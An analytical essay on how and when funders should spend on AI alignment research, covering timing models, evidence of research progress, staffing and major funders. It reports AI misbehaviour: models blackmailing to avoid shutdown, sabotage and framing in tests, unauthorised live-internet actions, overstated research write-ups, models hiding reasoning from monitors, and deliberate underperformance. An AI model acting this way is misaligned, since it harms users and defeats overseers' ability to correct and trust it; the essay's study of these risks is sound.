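At the best amount of early spending, the benefit of one more unit in the early case equals its harm in the late case, when each is weighted by its probability. The two effects nearly cancel close to that amount, so small errors lose little. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so an error of 20 percentage points causes about four times the loss of an error of 10. A funder unsure whether the probability of the early case is 10% or 30% can spend 33 and lose only about 2% whichever is right.

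### What a mistaken date costs

In December 2022 Cook used the full model to ask how much a funder would gain from better timelines. He compared short timelines, with a median of 2027, and medium timelines, with a median of 2039. He worked out the best spending schedule for each, then scored both schedules under both timelines. At medium difficulty, the discounted chances of success were:

| | If short timelines are right | If medium timelines are right |
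|---|---|---|
| Schedule for short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Schedule for medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who has wrongly planned for medium timelines gains 20% by switching to the right schedule, and one who has wrongly planned for short timelines gains 35%. Cook's summary instead gives 40% for the first funder and 20% for the second. The summary seems to have swapped the two, because Cook writes in his discussion that people wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain, which matches the worked figures of 20% and 35%.

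Smaller changes in the probability of short timelines, such as those under ten percentage points or from 40% to 60%, brought little or no gain. The flat top of the curve in the two-date example explains why. A funder has little reason to pay for research that might move its median from 2047 to 2050. Learning whether the AI Futures Project's 2027 or LEAP's 2050 was closer to the truth would be worth much more, because a funder that had planned confidently for the wrong date would have to change its whole schedule. This is true even though the two dates are for different milestones.

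*We need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late, whereas Cook's worked figures point the other way. The two-date example supports the paper's view when the error is large. A funder who acts as if p were 10% when it is really 50% loses 26%, while one who makes the reverse error loses only 10%, because the research it bought early is still useful at the late date.

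Early work is less durable in Cook's model, where research slowly goes out of date and influence fades within a few years. A funder who spends too early may therefore have to buy much of it again with less money. Saved capital also grows faster in the model. Whether it is worse to spend too early or too late therefore depends partly on what the money buys. Spending too early is a smaller risk for a durable research method than for a lobbying campaign that has to be repeated after every election.

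### How fast saved money grows

How fast savings grow can matter as much as the expected date. In the two-date example with p at 20%, the best early spending falls from 33 to 12 if unspent money doubles instead of growing by half. Raising p to 30% as well brings early spending back up to only 31. A funder that becomes both more worried about early arrival and more optimistic about its investments might therefore have no reason to change its budget.

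Some donors are very optimistic about investment returns. A commenter on Dickens's 2026 model thought it reasonable to expect 50 to 100% a year from funds that invest in AI. He also suggested that if AI and its suppliers grew from about 3% of the world's capital to most of it, owning those industries would return about 30 times the money over a decade, or roughly 40% a year. Dickens replied that a few excellent years are no reason to expect more, because other investors have seen the same results and prices should already reflect them.

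In Cook and Corlouer's model, high growth in a funder's capital raises the recommended spending rate, even though it also makes waiting more attractive. A funder whose capital grows by 20% a year can spend 15% of it and still end the year with more money, so a high spending rate may leave most of the spending for later.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers over 18 months of very fast progress. Savings effectively don't grow in this model. Safety research gets 5% of the computing power at first. The paper finds that if the company takes more for safety from its customers, it should take the largest share early, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. This lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 51%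 in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another.

In Gan's model, safety progress depends on the share of a company's computing power it gets, not the amount, so the company gains nothing by waiting until it has more chips. A foundation does gain by waiting, so the model is a poor guide to spending an endowment. Its results do match Cook's in another respect, because the company loses little by committing to a fixed safety share before it knows how well the research works, unless that research also makes its models more capable.

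### Inputs from 2021 and 2022

Cook and Corlouer's figures for capital, spending and dates all come from 2021 and 2022. Newer values mostly push towards faster spending.

The dates have changed most. In October 2022, when Cook and Corlouer took their figures, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 2040, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 2030 to 2072. By late October 2026, the median was November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median wait had fallen from more than 17 years to four. Cook and Corlouer's shortest case had a median eight years away, so the newer Metaculus median leaves less time than any case in their table. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would leave even less time.

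On this model, even a funder who trusts forecasts of later AGI should spend more than the 3% a year that funders were spending in 2022. LEAP's median of 2050 is now 24 years away. In 2022, the medians of 2040 and 2050 were 18 and 28 years away, so LEAP's date falls between those two columns, where the recommended rates run from 5 to 18%. LEAP's experts also give a one-in-five chance to no AGI this century, but even allowing for that, the last column, with rates of 5 to 15%, is a reasonable guide.

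Cook and Corlouer assumed $4 billion of capital for AI risk, based on roughly 15% of the $32.3 billion they attributed to effective altruism. That figure was soon out of date, because $17 billion of the total was the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. Without his wealth, the same 15% comes to about $2.3 billion. In their model, a smaller fund should spend more slowly because it needs time to grow before it can reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

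Since then the outlook for capital has reversed, and *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* expects about $50 billion a year of new charitable spending, though only part of it would go to AI. If one funder controlled that money, the model would imply a higher rate of spending. For an existing donor who doesn't control it, the new money is a reason to give sooner, before good projects have plenty of other funding offers. Kaufman, in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, considered giving from his savings for this reason, and Dickens says the same expectation significantly influences his giving.

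One newer estimate, however, supports less early spending. Cook and Corlouer count success as equally valuable whenever AGI arrives, apart from the 2% discount, whereas *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* estimates that the future is worth more on medium timelines than on short ones. If success at the late date in the two-date example were worth 1.4 times as much, the best early spending with p at 20% would fall from 33 to 18.

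### One funder and an endless supply of projects

The models also simplify how funders and projects behave. An early reader of Cook and Corlouer's work thought its general approach was sound for anyone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A foundation that controls only part of it also has to predict how other funders will respond. If it spends faster, they may decide that the urgent work is covered and save more, leaving total spending almost unchanged. Cook replied that AI safety funders share a goal, so treating them as a single funder is close enough.

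The same reader found mistakes that he thought made the exact numbers unreliable. One mistake affects spending after a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is imminent. The model uses a lower exponent for this last-minute spending, 0.05 instead of 0.3 for research, to reflect that it achieves less. This works as intended when money is counted in millions, where $500 million produces 6.5 units of research a year at the normal exponent and 1.4 at the lower one. But when money is counted in billions, the same sum produces 0.81 and 0.97, so last-minute spending appears to achieve more than ordinary spending. Cook pointed out that the main results assume no alarm, and said he would probably replace the lower exponent with a simple multiplier.

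The recommended rates would also have required a very large expansion. Spending 30% of $4 billion in one year comes to $1.2 billion, more than three times the total of about $365 million that Cook and Corlouer estimated the field had ever spent on research and influence. Their equations allow this jump because Cook and Corlouer assumed an endless supply of projects, each somewhat less useful than the last. They acknowledge that funders seemed to be short of people to vet projects and of good projects that could grow, and that increasing spending slowly might bring better returns than a sudden rise.

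Another reader suggested that funders might already be paying for every project that seemed worth doing, and that spending lavishly could damage the field's reputation. If grantmakers can find good uses for only 10% of their capital this year, their budget will be the same whether the expected date justifies spending 12% or 30%.

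## Whether more money produces better alignment

Researchers who model spending over time assume that extra money produces extra progress. Cook and Corlouer, for instance, assumed that doubling a year's research budget yields 23% more research. A grant lowers the risk from AI only if alignment research makes progress, the grant speeds up that progress, and the results improve safety more than they hasten more powerful systems. Someone can believe that the research works and still doubt that a foundation's money speeds it up.

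### Progress on current models

Some of the clearest recent evidence of progress concerns a fault that Anthropic publicised in 2025. In fictional tests, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different kinds of extra training on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both were trained on text collected before Anthropic described the tests, so neither could recognise them. The researchers mainly measured how often a model misbehaved in three invented dilemmas, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

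| Extra training given to Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these explained examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

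The advice worked as well as the best of the other training while using about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though it resembled the tests much less. Claude produced it by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, so nearly all the benefit came from the quality of the answers. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

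The advice also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate audits, which is dangerous because it hides the remaining problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 that way. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

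This is real progress. The researchers traced the fault to a gap in earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations in which the model had no tools, and found a cheap remedy. The remedy's effect on the risk of catastrophe is less clear. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. A test chosen for that purpose may be a poor gauge of danger. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out catastrophic actions, and that they don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

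Seven months later, a colleague, Lindsey (2026), was gloomier, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts partly agree, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method barely generalised. They differ over how far the better methods can be trusted, and events since May favour Lindsey. By then Anthropic was using those methods on every new production model, presumably including Claude Mythos 5. Yet in July that model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that incident and three others partly to poor operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness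 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic still considers the risk of catastrophe from its models low, although its rating for misalignment has risen from "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed it but asked only for minor changes.

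Low risk of this kind won't last if capabilities keep growing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is inclined to cause a catastrophe, and a 1% chance that it would succeed if it tried. The risk is 0.1%. If its successor is equally likely to have the inclination but has a 20% chance of success, the risk is 2%. To bring that back to 0.1%, alignment researchers would have to cut the chance of a bad inclination twentyfold, from 10% to 0.5%, in the time it takes to train one new model.

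Researchers are also losing one of their best ways to tell whether they have made such an improvement, which is to read a model's reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. It found that other methods can't yet fully replace reading the reasoning. Lindsey describes the same trend in Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

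Tests still provide some information. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes all its measurements as proxies, because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often tried to guess what a test was measuring respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases, which counts against the worry that models behave well only when they notice a test. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use. A funder can therefore use such scores to compare methods, but they are weak evidence of how much danger remains.

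### Why people draw opposite conclusions

Some researchers think the work is nearly done, and if they are right, more funding would achieve little. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Optimists point out that models learn human values from their training text, and that companies improve models in small steps, so developers can correct mistakes as they go.

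People who think alignment is unsolved still disagree about whether more money would help. Advocates of more funding take the incidents and the weak monitoring as evidence that the field is too small for its task. Those who would put slowing AI first think the field keeps repairing last year's models, and conclude that more money would fund more of those repairs.

Both try to infer the effect of extra effort from the size of the remaining problem, which can't be done. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20%. Another $100 million of research might lower it to 19%, in which case funders should provide the money at once, or only to 19.999%, in which case they should probably spend it on something else. Today's test scores, incidents and risk ratings could be the same in either case.

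The history of interpretability shows that results over a few years aren't a reliable guide either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a breakthrough in 2023 brought tens of millions of dollars into the field. By 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real ones, and simpler methods generally did as well at jobs such as lie detection. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems on which it could measure progress.

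The outlook changed again ten months later, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reported that in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, about 90% of the neuron responses had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi collects reactions ranging from OpenAI staff calling it a historic moment to interpretability researchers calling it fine. He thinks the work is important but doesn't mean interpretability will soon be solved. A foundation that set its interpretability budget by recent results would have raised it in 2023, cut it in 2025 and raised it again in late 2026, and might not have funded the work that led to the recovery.

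Lindsey's team at Anthropic has also moved away from its long-term agenda, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That makes sense for people who expect dangerous systems soon, but two of the leading company teams now put less into slow, fundamental work. A funder who expects advanced AI in the 2040s may therefore find that work more neglected than it was in 2024. There may be a good reason for this, though, since DeepMind's team changed direction after disappointing results.

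### People and the managers they need

Money can speed up research only if it buys something the field is short of. The usual candidates are trained people, research managers, computing power, and access to the most capable models.

The best public headcounts are rough. Arb Research estimated in 2025 that more than 500 people worked full-time on the routine adjustment of models, and that 10 to 50 worked on making models forget dangerous knowledge. On the Shallow Review website, *Reverse engineering* gives 100 to 200 people for that branch of interpretability, and *Other interpretability* gives another 30 to 60. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

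Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites a much-repeated comparison from a film, which is that more than 20,000 people work on AGI and fewer than 200 focus specifically on AI safety. The safety figure seems too low, because interpretability and the work on forgetting already add up to 140 to 310 people and are only part of the field. The film's figures must be old or based on a very narrow definition.

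Companies can enlarge the field much faster than a foundation can. In 2025, according to Arb Research, each of five large AI companies had less than 5% of its staff on safety, and one had less than 1%. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is now moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. Not all of them will do alignment research, but there are about as many of them as the lower estimate of people worldwide doing reverse-engineering interpretability. The transferred employees are already trained and have access to the models, and many of them stop working on capabilities when they move. A donor would need years to produce a hundred researchers of the same quality.

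New researchers also need supervision. If a fellowship pays for 100 newcomers and each experienced researcher can supervise five, it needs 20 supervisors, or between a tenth and a fifth of everyone in reverse-engineering interpretability. If supervision takes a fifth of their time, existing projects lose the equivalent of four full-time researchers until the newcomers become productive. That could make the programme a net loss for a funder who expects advanced AI in 2028. The lost time matters much less to a funder who expects it in 2040, and paying experienced researchers to manage others may then be a better use of money than another round of fellowships.

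### Computing power and access to models

Some useful alignment experiments need very little computing power. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. To repeat the advice experiment on an open model with 32 billion parameters, a team would need

6 × 32 billion × 3 million ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

which is about half an hour's work for one modern AI chip, though in practice the model would have to be spread over several. Producing good training text and trying many versions of it would cost far more. For work like this, a grant that pays for another researcher will usually achieve more than one that pays for chips. Testing whether the effect survives months of reinforcement learning on a frontier model is a different matter, and few outside the companies could afford it.

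Outside researchers could not have run the original experiment on Claude, however large their grant. Kutasov and colleagues started some of their experiments from the raw model underlying Sonnet 4, before Anthropic had trained it to act as an assistant, and used the company's own training environments. Only Anthropic has that model and those environments. Outsiders also study weaker systems than company staff do, because companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they release, as a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz points out.

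Open models are a partial substitute, as the Goodfire result shows. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the companies can tell whether Goodfire's techniques apply to models whose designs are secret, though it seems reasonable to expect that some of the work will carry over.

OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give outside experts more access by letting them work inside the companies as "embedded evaluators". Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's first is Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic will pay directly and already runs a joint business group with. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding. A donor could be unusually useful here, because an evaluator who depends on the company for income has a reason to go easy on it. But the money would be wasted if the company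 could still decide what the evaluator sees and publishes, and the rules on that aren't settled.

### What would show the effect of one more grant

The best evidence would come from comparing similar projects with and without a grant. A funder could rank its applicants, choose at random among those close to the cut-off, and follow all of them for several years. Large programmes such as the UK-led Alignment Project turn away enough applicants to make this possible. The funder could then check whether other researchers, including those inside companies, use a project's results, and whether its methods still work on models released two years later. Both would measure success better than counting papers.

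The comparison would also show how many rejected applicants found money elsewhere and did the work anyway, which would help estimate how much the grant added.

Testing whether grants help alignment projects succeed would require a large sample. Suppose 10% of projects produce something useful without a grant and 20% do with one. A study would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Few funders see 400 borderline alignment proposals in a year, so several would have to pool their data. If advanced AI arrives by 2030, the results could come too late to guide much spending.

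Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this for alignment grants. The evidence is mostly indirect: estimates of how money affects AI capabilities, the uneven history of interpretability, and grantmakers' own judgements. None of it would contradict a figure of 5% or 60% instead of Cook and Corlouer's 23%.

### AI doing alignment research

MacAskill and Davidson's case for saving depends partly on AI workers ending the shortage of people. Two studies from 2026 tested how close AI is to doing open-ended research, though neither tested alignment research in particular.

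In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Each spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their improvement shows little about whether they could have invented it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions whose answers hadn't been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

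These studies are small, and better models have come out since. The results are consistent with METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, where people still direct the work. The agents seem to be good at building and running experiments, but much worse at choosing a promising idea or recognising that a result is weak.

The engineering success in Kirgis and colleagues' study gives funders a reason to spend now. An alignment researcher who knows which experiment to run can already hand much of the programming to AI, so a modest budget for AI labour may make an existing team much more productive. The rejected results are also a reason to spend now, because recognising bad research takes people with years of training. Epoch AI's result is more mixed. It suggests that a funder who spent heavily on unsupervised AI researchers in 2026 would have wasted most of the money. Waiting for better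 models would avoid that waste, provided that models able to do the research arrive well before models able to take control.

Cheap research also creates a lot of checking work. Suppose that for the same price, a human team produces five results, three of them correct, and AI agents produce 100 results, ten of them correct. An expert needs a week to check each result, and 20 weeks of expert time are available. The experts can check all the human team's results and find the three correct ones, but they can check only 20 of the agents' results, of which about two will be correct. Halving the checking time would let the same experts find about four. Research on faster checking therefore makes money saved for AI labour more valuable, and a funder who plans to buy that labour in 2030 should pay for the research beforehand.

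Alignment research done by AI may need human checking more than capability research does. Researchers can test whether a new training method raises a model's scores, but a mistaken argument that a model is safe may look sound until the model does harm. In *The Curve Bends You*, thezvi argues that alignment is one of the hardest things for an AI to get right even if it means well, and that each generation of AI would amplify the mistakes of the one before. An AI might also do the work badly on purpose, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a 2026 project to test defences against this. Neither possibility rules out using AI to help. The danger is much smaller when human researchers choose the questions and check the answers than in the unsupervised research thezvi has in mind, though it would grow if competition pushed companies to check less.

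### Whether alignment work hastens advanced AI

Even successful alignment research could do harm, because it makes AI more useful. Businesses won't give an unreliable agent access to their accounts or customers. Once researchers make it reliable, AI companies earn more from it and can spend the money on training a stronger one. They can also trust it with more of their own research. The best-known example is training models to follow instructions and respond to human feedback, which began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT.

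How much this matters depends on the size of the two effects. If, as assumed earlier, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then each day lost before advanced AI arrives leaves more risk in place. A project that cuts the remaining risk by 0.01% then does as much harm as good if it also brings advanced AI about eight hours closer. If 20,000 people are working on AGI, as the film claims, they do about 19 person-years of work in eight hours. A safety team of ten that achieved this cut in two years would therefore do more harm than good only if it advanced capabilities about as much as ten ordinary capability researchers would in the same period.

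Most work on detecting sabotage or testing for hidden goals is probably far below the break-even point. Work on making agents more dependable might reach it, and a single idea that every company adopts could have a far larger effect than an average team. The break-even point is also lower if the project does less for safety than its funders hope.

Defenders of alignment research reply that companies would develop the commercially useful part anyway, since customers pay for it. This is a good answer to the charge that the research does harm, but it also means that donors who fund such work add little to safety. Both points favour grants for research that companies have little reason to fund.

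Companies can also let safety research benefit first from new models. Mathur reports that Anthropic will try barring staff from using each model that advances the frontier for capabilities research for 14 days after training. During that time, staff may use the model for alignment and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Two weeks is short, but even a brief head start could be valuable if AI is doing much of the research.

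The same announcement gives the objection some support. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks while it raised its safety and security standards. If a company waits until it has met a standard, better alignment methods will shorten the wait. This does no harm if the methods make the model safer, since the company reaches the same level of safety sooner. But if they improve only the test scores, as training on near-copies of the blackmail test did, the company goes ahead early with a model that is no safer. Before paying for a method that raises a safety score, a funder should ask for results on tests the method's developers never saw.

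## Whether the field still lacks money, and how funders decide

Philanthropists, governments and AI companies together probably spend about a billion dollars a year on technical alignment research. Nobody publishes a full total, and the partial totals differ mainly because people disagree about what to include.

### What each count includes

Coefficient Giving is the field's largest philanthropic funder, and the spending it reports varies widely with what it counts. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Berger (2025), put its 2024 spending on technical safety research at roughly $50 million. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million and $351 million for those two years because it also counts security and field-building, such as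 programmes that train new researchers.

Other donors give less, and it is harder to tell how much of their money goes to technical research. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million to reducing AI risk in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund typically gives $30 million to $40 million a year. Both sums include policy work. If a bit under half of this money went to technical research, as at Coefficient, then philanthropic funding for that research, including Coefficient's, was about $200 million in 2025.

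Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 under its broader definition. Technical research made up 27% of that category in 2024 and 45% in 2025. The same shares of $1 billion would be $270 million to $450 million this year. Many of the grants cover two or three years, so researchers will spend the money more slowly than Coefficient commits it.

Government spending is smaller and even harder to separate. But *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which lists individual grants, concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That conclusion is unreliable because the list must be missing a lot of philanthropy. It has about $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, yet Coefficient alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. The $159 million listed for the UK AI Security Institute covers several years and includes a large government taskforce as well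 as research grants.

AI companies don't publish what they spend on alignment. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If the companies employ 300 such people at $2 million a year each, their pay comes to $600 million a year. The $2 million figure is a guess, based on Coefficient Giving's remark that people it tries to recruit could earn millions a year at the companies. Including computing power would raise the estimate, and excluding safety staff who don't work on alignment would lower it.

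| Source | What the published figures cover | Rough yearly amount for technical alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Grants, often including security, training and policy | $200 million in 2025; perhaps $300–600 million committed in 2026 |
| Governments | Grants and the cost of public institutes, over several years | Tens of millions |
| AI companies | No spending figures | Several hundred million, before computing power |

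Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient, told Forbes India that "hundreds of billions of dollars" were going into making AI more capable. Even if that means only $200 billion, a billion for alignment would be 50 cents for every $100 spent on capabilities. Society could easily afford more, but we can't tell from this comparison whether another $100 million would achieve anything.

### How Coefficient Giving came to spend faster

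Coefficient has funded AI safety since 2015, when it was called Open Philanthropy. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Berger still explains the original decision as a bet on an unlikely event with very large consequences. A funder can use the same reasoning to act on a 10 to 20% chance of early arrival.

That forecast didn't lead to heavy spending on technical research. In March 2025 Berger wrote that the previous year's rate of spending had been "too slow" and that Coefficient was trying to catch up. He blamed difficulty in hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. He also thought Coefficient had been slow to notice that better models were making technical research more productive. He didn't cite a belief that advanced AI was far away. A more accurate forecast might have led Coefficient to try harder to hire,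 but the forecast alone wouldn't have provided people to assess the grants.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was part of the attempt to catch up. It offered about $40 million over five months across 21 research areas, with much more available if enough good proposals came in. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and most grants were expected to range from $50,000 to $5 million. The call was partly a test of how much money researchers wanted.

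In the call, Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for funding the work. One was that AI might automate most knowledge workers' tasks "in just a few years", so developers would need ways to control systems of roughly human ability. The other was that later systems could far exceed human ability and make those methods fail. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that basic research can take decades to become useful, but thought there might still be time for such research to help.

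In practice the call favoured the nearer problem. Most of its eight preferred topics, such as detecting models that fake good behaviour during training, could be studied on existing language models. It set a high bar for new "moonshots" aimed at superintelligence. This made a researcher with an unusual long-range idea less likely to get money from the field's main funder, which is a reason for another donor to consider such proposals.

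The call helped Coefficient Giving make more than 200 technical grants in 2025. By March 2026, Coefficient thought a lack of funding and talent, rather than a lack of useful research ideas, was holding the field back. Berger admitted that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted progress much better than he had. Even so, he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time setting up organisations that could use more money later.

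Funding then rose almost threefold. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Just 12 days after a first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

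Coefficient Giving says it is making the increase mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and a wave of new donations may follow, which organisations need time to prepare for. It doesn't give a probability for either. It adds that most of its work would be worth doing even if AI arrives late, and that only one team plans specifically for early arrival, while the others plan for a range of dates.

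Coefficient also changed how it approves grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Cutting a decision from two months to 12 days saves a project about seven weeks, or 3% of the time left if advanced AI is four years away. The larger gain is that each grantmaker can handle more grants. Staff time is still the main limit on Coefficient's impact. Shorter investigations will probably let through more weak projects.

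### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the project had £27 million (about $36 million) from a coalition of public and private funders, including Canadian and Australian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

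The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. In one funded project, the non-profit LawZero is building an AI system with a separate component that checks its hypotheses. In another, economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to controlling AI. Canada made a small contribution: in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Brooks (2026) describes four projects that each receive $165,000 for a year, possibly with a second year to follow.

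The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) justifies the programme without a forecast, arguing that alignment will make people trust AI and so speed up its adoption. This reason holds whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060, but it gives ministers little guidance on how fast to spend.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that AI may advance very quickly, and that AGI may depend on breakthroughs that change which safety methods work. OpenAI therefore wants outsiders to study ideas that its own staff are unlikely to pursue, as a hedge against being wrong about methods. The paper doesn't predict when advanced AI will arrive, and this hedge makes sense without such a prediction.

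The UK government promised a second round of the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* for summer 2026. According to a later notice on the project's site, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Such gaps are a problem for academic research, because a professor who wants to hire someone for three years needs to know that the money will last.

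### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that appoints OpenAI's board and owns 26% of the company. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Axios reporter Bradley Olson (2026) values that stake at about $130 billion. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the foundation had made $130 million in grants by mid-2026 and planned to give away $1 billion during the year. That $1 billion is less than 1% of the stake's value.

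Very little of the $1 billion may reach alignment. The foundation's four areas are life sciences, economic impact, communities and AI resilience. AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. If the foundation split its money equally among the four areas, and then equally within AI resilience, model safety would get about $62 million. It hasn't promised an equal split. The bulletin's account of its plans includes no forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

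### What Anthropic's listing has made available

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Many of its 5,300 employees may also give, but most can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

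Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe built the model behind Berger's figure of about $40 billion a year in new philanthropy, which has been widely reported as his own projection. She estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that donors who spent 10% of that each year would give about $40 billion. That would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He added that he had "basically no idea" how much would come through Coefficient.

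| Money | Amount | Status | Share promised to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offer price | Pledged | None announced |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion at the offer price | Planned, under company ownership | None announced |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | About $130 billion | Owned, but mostly not yet turned into grants | Part of AI resilience |
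| Tuna and Moskovitz's remaining wealth, late 2025 | About $21 billion | Partly in their foundation, partly private | No fixed share |
| Coefficient's AI commitments in 2026 | Over $1 billion | Allocated or expected this year | Probably $270–450 million |

Adding up the figures would count some money twice, because Coefficient's grants come mostly from the wealth of Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz.

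Anthropic has also said that its safety and interpretability research will mostly stay inside the company, and that the new fund is for other kinds of giving. So far it has suggested using the fund to respond to AI's effects on jobs. The fund could therefore become one of the largest in the world without paying for any independent alignment research.

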